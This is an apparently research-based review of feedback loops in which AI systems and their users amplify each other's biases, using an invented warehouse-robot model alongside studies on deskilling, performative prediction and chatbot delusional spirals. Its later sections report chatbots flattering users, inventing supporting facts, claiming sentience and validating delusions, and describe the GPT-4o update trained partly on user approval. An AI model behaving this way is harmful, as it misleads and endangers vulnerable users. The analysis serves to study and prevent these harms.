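| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
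| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants were two to three times as likely to defer when they thought the answers came from an AI, regardless of the true source. The bias they learned depended more on the answers than on their supposed source. Participants who thought the classifier was a person deferred half as often as those who knew what it was, yet learned more than half as much bias. An operator who distrusts the robot and often overrides it might therefore still pick up some of its bias.

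### Accurate machines and unnoticed influence

In a second experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs, which they believed were AI. One always gave the correct percentage, and another gave answers about 25 points too high on average. The third made random errors as large as the biased program's, but in both directions.

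Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high when they worked with the biased program. The program with random errors caused no significant bias. People seem to average a machine's output much as a learning robot averages its operator's passes. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased program. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

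Working with the accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and another 50 people who worked only with this program improved by 3.6 points. Participants committed to an estimate before they saw the program's answer, so this improvement, like the bias, was in their own judgement. The same process could help the warehouse operator, because working with a robot that kept to 60 cm would tend to teach the operator to leave 60 cm.

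Participants misjudged how much the programs had influenced them. They said the accurate program had affected them most and reported no more influence from the biased program than from the one with random errors. But by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased program had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Operators may therefore be wrong, even if sincere, when they tell a supervisor whether the robot has changed their driving.

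The effect's strength varies widely between tasks. With the faces, participants ended up about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the classifier's rate of "more sad" answers. With the dots, even those who worked only with the biased program took on about a fifth of its bias. Neither figure can be used to estimate the effect on a warehouse operator.

A third experiment tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. One hundred participants saw six photographs of people of different race and gender and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after viewing the generated images for 1.5 seconds each. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4%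 to 27.3%. There is no exact correct answer to compare these choices with, but white men make up far less than 85% of financial managers in the United States and Britain.

### Errors that outlast the machine

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making a machine's errors after it stops giving advice. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. The rule was to go by whichever colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

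In an experiment with 199 people, those who worked with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the AI was switched off, those who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. They also tended to repeat the AI's error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never assessed.

Another experiment, with 197 people, varied whether participants worked with the AI first or alone first. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% afterward without it, a drop that was not statistically significant. The others had an error rate of 7% alone, which rose to 37% when they began using the AI. Practicing without the AI first did not protect people, contrary to what Vicente and Matute had expected. About 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes,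 but noticing did not help much.

One explanation is that people had stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. Vicente and Matute think it more likely that people had learned a wrong rule, since the errors spread to samples the AI had never judged. The test without the AI came in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the errors would persist the next day or the next month. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect they found lasts.

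Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the task with 175 students and told some of them beforehand how often the AI was right or wrong. Among those who weren't told, the error rate on the critical samples fell from 29% with the AI to 19% without it. This experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so it can't show how much of the 19% the AI had caused. A later experiment in the same paper included such a group, and people with AI support made more errors than that group, even after a warning.

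The students who heard nothing about accuracy made the most errors but gave the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%). But to avoid a systematic error, people need to know which cases the machine gets wrong. A warehouse operator may likewise know that the robot is imperfect without suspecting the gap it leaves.

### Agreement as confirmation

When two people who have worked independently reach the same answer, each has good reason to feel more confident. Suppose a pallet blocks an aisle and the operator thinks the left side is wider, a judgement the operator gets right 70% of the time. If a separate sensor that is right 80% of the time also indicates left, the probability that left is wider rises to

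(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

But if the robot has learned to copy this operator's choices, it will go left whether the operator is right or wrong. Its choice then adds no information, and the probability stays at 70%. An operator who doesn't know how the robot learned may still treat the match as a second opinion.

Agreement from the classifier seems to make people less likely to change their answers. In a supplementary experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people who judged the faces alone changed about 4% of their answers when given the chance. When the classifier agreed with them, people changed only 0.3%.

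Experts also respond to agreement. Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched expert judgement (cited in von Felten, 2025, *Beyond Isolation*). Von Felten argues that human and machine biases can strengthen or weaken each other and that researchers should study them together, but presents no new data.

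*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that chatbots that readily agree with their users increase trust and dependence, and make users less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. A robot that drives exactly as its operator would may win trust in a similar way, and the better it has learned the operator's habits, the less reliable that trust is as a sign of safety.

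### Losing skill through disuse

An operator who seldom steers gets little practice. The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a flexible camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They compared bowel examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI software in the three months before it came into routine use and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precursor of bowel cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so differences in the mix of patients or the time of year might explain part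 of the drop.

A trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced ones, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. Neither group's share changed significantly from before the software to after it.

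The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while people rely on an aid and recover once it is gone. If so, robot operators would be least skilled when the robot fails and they have to take over without warning. But the Norwegian trial may also have missed a real loss of skill. Three of its less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial was long enough that ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

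Training with an aid may even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports better results in later examinations for those who had trained with detection software, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

Unlike the other processes, skill loss does not push the operator towards the machine's particular error. A warehouse operator out of practice might overestimate some gaps and underestimate others. This is dangerous because the operator is less likely to notice that the robot's passes have become too close.

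### Blaming the wrong cause

Operators could still correct a drifting machine if bad results led them to the cause, but this is harder when the results arrive late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had people play a naval strategy game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence, once a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should attack, and another recommended how many should defend. Players received the final score only at the end of each game. The analysis covered 26 players.

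Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, and their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. The advisers were well trained in the harder games and poorly trained in the easy ones, so the effect of bad advice is difficult to separate from that of a hard game.

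In the warehouse, a monthly report might list three near misses. An operator who blames the robot's speed may slow it down for weeks and leave the 50 cm gap unchanged. Because the robot learns from corrections, it would then learn to drive slowly, in addition to driving too close.

### Operators who resist the machine

People also reject help from machines, even good ones. In the faces experiment, participants kept their own answer in two thirds of their disagreements with the classifier. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to use it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Vicente and Matute, reviewing earlier work, note that people who see an AI fail at the start follow its advice less, and that this caution can make them too reluctant to use it.

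Giving a system feedback can reduce trust in it. In a 2020 experiment with a simulated system that detected objects in images, Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan found that people who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether or not it improved in response. This may be because correcting a machine requires looking for its mistakes. The warehouse operator corrects the robot each time they move the joystick, so their trust might fall over time, which would counteract automation bias.

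But distrust does not necessarily protect against the loop. An operator who distrusts a robot that correctly leaves 60 cm will override it more often, and each override to 50 cm gives the robot another biased example to learn from. The operator also loses the benefit that people in the dots experiment got from the accurate program.

### How closely these tasks resemble steering a robot

Estimating the share of moving dots comes closest to the warehouse operator's judgement. In both tasks, people estimate a quantity from a brief view and can make small errors in a consistent direction. But the participants in the dot task didn't control anything, and no one could get hurt.

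Colonoscopy comes closest to steering because the doctor guides an instrument by hand and watches a live image while software runs. But the software never moves the instrument, and the studies did not examine software that learned from the doctor using it.

The drone experiment was less like operating a robot than it looks, because the simulated drone flew itself and participants only pressed a button to classify objects. That task resembles confirming a robot's detections. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would probably control the vehicle, which might make the effect of AI errors stronger or weaker. Judging faces and tissue samples is also classification. The naval game is more like supervising a fleet, where a person assigns machines to tasks and later learns the results. Choosing a likely financial manager has the least in common with steering.

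Shared control also makes the operator's own judgement harder to observe. In the faces and dots experiments, people answered before they saw the machine's answer, so the researchers could measure how their judgement changed. In the warehouse, the operator and the machine jointly produce the recorded gap, so such a change would show clearly only on passes the operator steers alone.

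## What happens when the loop repeats

Each update of the warehouse robot starts another round of the loop, with an operator the robot has already changed. Over many rounds, the error may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly the robot and the operator influence each other. The evidence comes mainly from theoretical models, plus one analysis of real chatbot conversations.

### A small model of the warehouse

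The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It measures errors as shortfalls, in centimetres below the 60 cm rule. The operator's original shortfall, *b*, is 10 cm, and the robot's shortfall, *r*, is 0 on delivery. Once the two work together, the operator's shortfall *h* lies somewhere between them:

*h* = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wr*

Here *w* measures how strongly the robot influences the operator. At 0 the operator ignores the robot, and at 1 the operator leaves the same gap as the robot.

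At each update, the robot moves towards a shortfall of *ah*, where *a* is the amplification in one round. A robot that copies the operator exactly has *a* = 1, and one that enlarges the operator's error has a higher value. The robot covers only a fraction *s* of the distance, because older records still count. Its next shortfall, *r*′, is

*r*′ = *r* + *s*(*ah* − *r*)

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should write down models of this general kind. In the paper's scheme, the user and the AI system each have an internal state and a rule for updating it, and each one's output is an input to the other's rule.

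Putting the first equation into the second gives

*r*′ = [1 − *s*(1 − *aw*)]*r* + *sa*(1 − *w*)*b*

If the number in square brackets is below 1, the robot gets closer to a resting point with every update. For any learning speed *s* above 0 and up to 1, this happens exactly when *a* × *w* is below 1. Setting *r*′ equal to *r* gives the resting point:

*r* = *a*(1 − *w*)*b* / (1 − *aw*)

If something makes the robot 1 cm worse, the operator gets *w* cm worse, and the robot then learns another *a* × *w* cm of error from the operator. If *a* × *w* is less than 1, the added error shrinks toward zero as the loop repeats. The resting point does not depend on the learning speed, so a robot that learns more slowly reaches the same point later.

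Suppose *a* = 1.2, *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5:

| Updates so far | Robot's shortfall | Operator's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 2 | 5.4 cm | 7.7 cm |
| 4 | 8.9 cm | 9.4 cm |
| 6 | 11.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| 8 | 12.5 cm | 11.2 cm |
| In the long run | 15.0 cm | 12.5 cm |

The operator improves at first, because the new robot sets a good example. From the fifth update on, the operator does worse than when working alone. If the site withdraws any robot with a shortfall above 12 cm, it would withdraw this one at the eighth update. With monthly updates, a three-month trial would end while the operator still appeared to benefit from the robot.

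When *a* = 1, both shortfalls end at 10 cm for any *w* below 1. The loop then copies the bias without enlarging it, though the operator still loses the early improvement.

### Runaway and slow recovery

If the robot's pull rises to *w* = 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, *a* × *w* is 1.08 and the robot's shortfall never settles. Each increase in the shortfall is 4% larger than the one before, so the shortfall itself eventually grows by about 4% per update. By update 42, the equation gives a shortfall of more than 60 cm, at which the robot would be driving into people. A collision, a built-in limit or an alarmed operator would stop the growth before then.

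The runaway loop looks safer at first because it passes the 12 cm limit at update 15, while the loop that settles passes it at update 8. An operator who follows the robot closely also does so while the robot is still performing well, which gives it little bias to learn.

A loop that settles can still be dangerous. In the next table, *a* = 1.2 and *s* = 0.5 are fixed, and the robot's pull on the operator varies. The last column shows how many updates it takes to halve a disturbance, such as one caused by a stand-in operator driving badly for a week.

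| *w* | *a* × *w* | Robot's final shortfall | Updates to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 cm | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 cm | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30 cm | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 60 cm | 34 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | No limit | Never |

At *w* = 0.8, the loop is mathematically stable, but it settles with the robot touching pedestrians. Recovery also slows sharply as *a* × *w* approaches 1, because each echo is then nearly as strong as the one before. An assessor could measure this slowing without knowing *a* or *w*.

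The same slowness makes it hard to leave a bad habit. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes a measure for recommender systems called the barrier-to-exit, which estimates how much effort a user must make before the system recognises that their preference has changed. Suppose the warehouse loop has settled at a shortfall of 15 cm, and a training course then removes the operator's own bias completely. With *w* = 0.5, the operator still leaves 7.5 cm too little on the first day back, because the robot still leaves too little. The robot needs 13 updates to bring its shortfall below 1 cm. It would need four if it did not influence the operator.

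### Conditions for settling

The threshold in the warehouse model is a simple case of a published theorem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data on which engineers later retrain them. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

The sensitivity *ε*, much like *w*, measures how much the data change when the model changes. The ratio *β*/*γ*, much like *a*, limits how far a retrained model can move when its data change. For a robot that learns by minimising its squared error, *β* equals *γ* and *ε* equals *w*, so the condition becomes *w* < 1. The warehouse model gives the same condition when *a* = 1.

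The theorem also assumes that people respond smoothly. Suppose an operator keeps 65 cm away whenever the robot has been passing closer than 55 cm, and 50 cm away otherwise. A robot that learns only from the latest passes would alternate between 50 and 65 cm forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set value.

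Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. The engineer keeps the successive versions a training method produces and picks among them at random. The result holds however people respond to the models, provided the training method's average error over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

But stability here means only that no other model would fit the resulting data better. A robot that shares its operator's 10 cm shortfall meets that condition, so the theorem does not rule out the bias.

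*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) reports a threshold that depends on the number of users. In its model, several people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines the estimates of all the people. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

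With *N* − 1 people, the group settles on a false value with certainty if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

Here *λ*₁ is the AI's trust in each person and *λ*₂ is each person's trust in the AI. At or below the threshold, the estimates converge to the truth. The error starts by chance in the early measurements, and the group's members repeat it to each other with growing confidence, even though nobody in this model starts with a bias.

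With one person, the threshold is met only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself. With 100 people, it is met if everyone gives the other side slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group grows, which would raise the number of people needed.

Adding operators to the warehouse model does not strengthen the loop, because the robot averages their behaviour. The equations stay the same, with *b* as the average of the operators' original biases. The model of Qiu and colleagues adds up evidence instead, so a hundred people repeating the AI's view back to it count as a hundred confirmations. The warehouse model would be closer to theirs if the robot grew more certain with every matching record and gained more trust as a result.

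Averaging still spreads bias from one person to another. Suppose an operator with a 10 cm bias and an operator with none train the same robot equally. With *a* = 1.2 and *w* = 0.5, the robot ends up leaving 7.5 cm too little, and the operator who started without a bias ends up leaving 3.75 cm too little.

### Retraining on the machine's own outputs

A robot can also learn from its own driving. If the operator leaves the joystick alone during a pass, the robot may store that pass as an example of how to drive. After a few months, most of its training data may be passes it drove itself.

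Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed this problem for models that learn from the internet. In each round, the training data gain *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and engineers then retrain the model on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias never departs from that of the human examples by more than

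((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × *δ*

Here *δ* is the largest difference between a model's bias and the bias of its training data. It must not increase as the dataset grows.

A warehouse example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the operator steers a fifth of the recorded passes and always falls 10 cm short, and the robot drives the rest. Each newly trained robot falls 2 cm further short than the average of its data. In the long run, the robot's shortfall satisfies

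*r* = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8*r* + 2

so *r* is 20 cm, which is 10 cm more than the operator's. The bound also gives 10 cm, as 5 × 2. If the operator steered half the passes, the robot would settle at 14 cm. If the operator steered none, it would get 2 cm worse in every round without end.

Fresh human examples therefore limit how far the robot drifts, but only as long as the people providing them don't change. If the operator moves halfway towards the robot, as in the earlier example with *w* = 0.5, the robot settles at 30 cm instead of 20 cm. Taori and Hashimoto assume that people keep labelling examples as they did at the start. They also measure bias relative to the human examples, so the operator's original 10 cm shortfall would count as correct under their bound.

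The size of *δ* depends partly on how the machine chooses its answers. A robot that always takes the more likely side of an aisle increases its operator's bias, and each retraining on its own passes would make its data more one-sided. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with no visible differences between the two groups. If a classifier labels an equal number of new photographs all as nurses, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. If it randomly labels two thirds of them as nurses, the share stays at 67%.

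Their experiments with real models gave mixed results. A simple image classifier stayed stable, while gender bias grew quickly in a system that labelled people's roles in photographs. In text generation, toxic and repetitive language increased, but much less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely sequence.

### Learning only where the machine looks

The warehouse robot's choices also determine what it can learn about. If it always passes pallets on the left, it collects no records of passing on the right.

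Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed how this loop can turn a tiny difference into an extreme one. They modelled software that sends one police officer to one of two districts each day. The software chooses the district by drawing a ball from an urn, in which each district has its own colour of ball. It then returns the ball and, if the officer discovers a crime, adds another of the same colour. It gets no data about the other district that day.

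If the officer would find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, a fair split would send about 52% of patrols to the second. The urn model eventually sends all of them there, because each discovery adds a ball for that district, which makes further visits and discoveries there more likely. If the two crime rates are equal, the model settles on a random split, and the starting number of balls of each colour affects which splits are likely.

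Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district's fair share of patrols was 56.7%, but the model moved towards sending every patrol there.

Crimes that residents report reach the software wherever the officer is, so they weaken the loop. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the second district 53.6% of patrols, close to the fair 52.4%. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, whatever the police do. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions seemed prone to runaway even with many reported crimes.

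In the warehouse, a sensor that measured every gap would serve a similar purpose to residents' reports, but joystick corrections would not, because they come only from passes the operator watches.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) gives a more general account of what a selective machine fails to learn. It starts from iterated learning, an idea from research on the evolution of language, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced. This sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. The paper then lets what the algorithm has learned so far determine what the user sees next.

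In the long run, the algorithm's view becomes a mixture of its starting assumptions and the bias that its own selection introduces. An algorithm that shows only its highest-rated item can discover that this item is poor, but not that a hidden item is good. Nasraoui and Shafto use the term "blind spot" for the items that users are very unlikely to see. Their analysis is preliminary and includes no experiment, but it explains why more rounds may not help. For example, a robot that never passes on the right can run for years without finding out whether the right side is safer.

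### Belief spirals with flattering chatbots

Since 2025, researchers have built several models of how people become convinced of false ideas in long conversations with chatbots. These models are useful for the warehouse case because they cover both the person and the chatbot over many rounds, although a conversation carries far more information than a joystick does.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who draws correct conclusions from evidence but trusts the chatbot to report it honestly. The user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. Sometimes the chatbot reports one of them at random. Otherwise it flatters the user by reporting whatever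 best supports the opinion, even if it has to invent something.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. An undecided user becomes over 99% certain of the claim once the replies for it outnumber those against it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. Almost no users became this certain of the false claim with an honest chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered. Even flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate clearly above the honest chatbot's.

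Limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because it could still choose the facts that suited the user. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped, but they remained at some risk when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies. Heavier flattery was easier to detect. The spirals depend on the user's trust in the chatbot and can occur even when the user reasons correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a user with no confirmation bias will still be misled if the chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world.

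Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replaced unlimited growth with a curve that flattens. They describe the user's conviction as *H*, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives the false view. For a user with no initial leaning, and with letters changed to avoid confusion with the warehouse model, conviction changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *GH* − 2*k* sinh(*H*)

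The loop's strength *G* is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user responds to flattery. The last term is the user's tendency to return to doubt, and *k* sets its strength. This tendency grows roughly in proportion to *H* while conviction is weak, and much faster once conviction is strong.

If *G* is below 2*k*, the user returns to being undecided. Above that threshold, the user settles on one of two convictions, and small differences at the start can decide which. With *k* = 0.5 and *G* = 1.5, for example, the user ends up about 84% sure of either the true view or the false one.

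Outside evidence works differently here than in the warehouse model. Weak evidence only slightly lowers the user's confidence in the false view. When the evidence exceeds a certain strength, the user can no longer settle on the false view, so they move to the true one and stay there even after the evidence stops. If operators behave like this, one strong correction could do more good than many mild ones, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test their equation on people.

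*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model to real conversations with chatbots. Nineteen people, most of whom had contacted a support group for those harmed by chatbots, donated logs containing 390,447 messages. A language model marked each message that endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each marked message raised the chance that the person or the chatbot would endorse a delusion later, and how quickly that effect faded.

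The model fitted the logs much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which supports the idea of a two-way loop. A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but took almost twice as long to halve.

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect, raising the odds of another delusional message from the chatbot by a factor of about three on average, compared with 1.3 for the user's messages. In the small warehouse model, the robot's earlier output doesn't directly affect its later output, but it would if the robot read a stored profile or learned from its own passes. Correcting the operator might then have little effect until someone also cleared the robot's record.

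The donors had all suffered harm, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary users. There was also no experiment, so some outside event could have driven both sides of a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), an earlier simulation, found that paranoia passed in both directions over 300 dialogues, but a program played the user.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The small warehouse model assumes that *a* stays the same however large the error becomes, which can't be true of every task. An error in centimetres has no limit until the robot touches someone, but a bias towards one of two answers can't exceed 50 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot's face classifier, for example, had an *a* of 5, yet a second classifier trained on its 15-point bias could enlarge that bias at most 3.3 times. Growth in such a task must slow down and stop, though possibly only when the machine gives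 the same answer every time.

The model also assumes that the operator's original 10 cm bias stays the same however far the robot drifts. This assumption makes the model more likely to predict a stable loop, and it may be wrong, since Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's errors after it had stopped advising them.

Suppose that at each update, a tenth of the difference between the operator's current shortfall and the original one becomes permanent. With *a* = 1.2 and *w* = 0.5, the loop no longer settles, and both errors eventually grow by about 2% per update. The threshold no longer applies, and any *a* above 1 leads to runaway, however weak the robot's pull, because the operator no longer has a fixed level to return to. The loop still settles if the robot copies the operator faithfully (*a* = 1).

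Outside correction has the opposite effect. Suppose that after every update an engineer measures the robot's gap against the 60 cm rule and removes part of the shortfall. In the runaway case with *w* = 0.9, removing more than about 4% each time makes the loop settle. Removing 5% leaves a final shortfall of 47.5 cm, while removing 20% reduces it to 2.9 cm. A correction that stops the growth may therefore still be far too weak to keep people safe.

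To find out which of these cases applies to a real system, researchers would need to estimate *a* and *w* from records of every round. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on recommender systems and finds that such records are missing. Existing data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and outsiders don't know how often companies retrain their systems. The paper calls for data that show, for each round, what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. A warehouse could log its robot's passes and its operator's steering, but it would probably need the robot's maker to supply the retraining history.

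## Cases in deployed systems, and how far they reach robots

Several systems in public use show parts of the loop, and the most detailed records come from chatbots. How much of the loop a case covers depends on whether the system learned from its user, whether the user measurably changed, and whether anyone checked the result against an outside reference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

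To update such a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

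OpenAI believes that the changes in this update together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score it two points below. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower, and training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though users' preference for flattery hasn't changed.

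The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, including those about its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. No release test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

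Some of the expert testers who try out each new version by talking to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite their impressions, OpenAI released the update because the measurements were favourable and trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

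OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to run an earlier trial with volunteers.

In its shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. But the user is still the judge of long-term satisfaction, and a warehouse operator who is happy with 50 cm today may be just as happy with it in a year. A test for sycophancy can instead compare the model's answers with a standard set in advance. OpenAI already had such a standard in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

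The update shows that a system trained partly on approval can pass its checks and fail in use, although the explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI itself. The case does not show the rest of the feedback loop. OpenAI reported no measurement of how users changed, and it withdrew the update before their reactions could shape another update. The ratings also came from many people, so no user received a model fitted to their own errors.

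### Long conversations and false beliefs

A chatbot can adapt to one person without retraining, because it reads the earlier conversation before each reply. *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a shared delusion, describes how this could strengthen a false belief. The chatbot affirms a user's suspicion, the user takes the reply as independent support and writes a more confident message, and that message shapes the next reply.

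According to the paper, the risk is probably greater for people who are isolated, or whose illness leads them to form firm beliefs on little evidence, but it calls many aspects of the proposal speculative. Its simulation shows that a chatbot can pick up paranoia from a conversation, but not how a person would respond, because a program played the user.

Some of the evidence about people comes from case reports. Chandra and colleagues describe a man with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

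*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Many reports described isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four described a death by suicide.

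Such reports can alert doctors to a possible harm and describe what it looks like. They can't show how common it is, because reporting was voluntary and nearly always prompted by a belief that a chatbot had caused harm. They also can't establish the cause, since someone who is already becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot for hours. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and the raters initially agreed only about 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions.

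In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period began with the GPT-4o update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but add that growing chatbot use might explain the pattern. The withdrawn update was available for less than a week, so it is unlikely to account for six months of cases by itself.

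Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the content of the chat logs from the 19 people whose conversations Mehta and colleagues modelled. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human majority on about 78% of a checked sample. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might write more of them.

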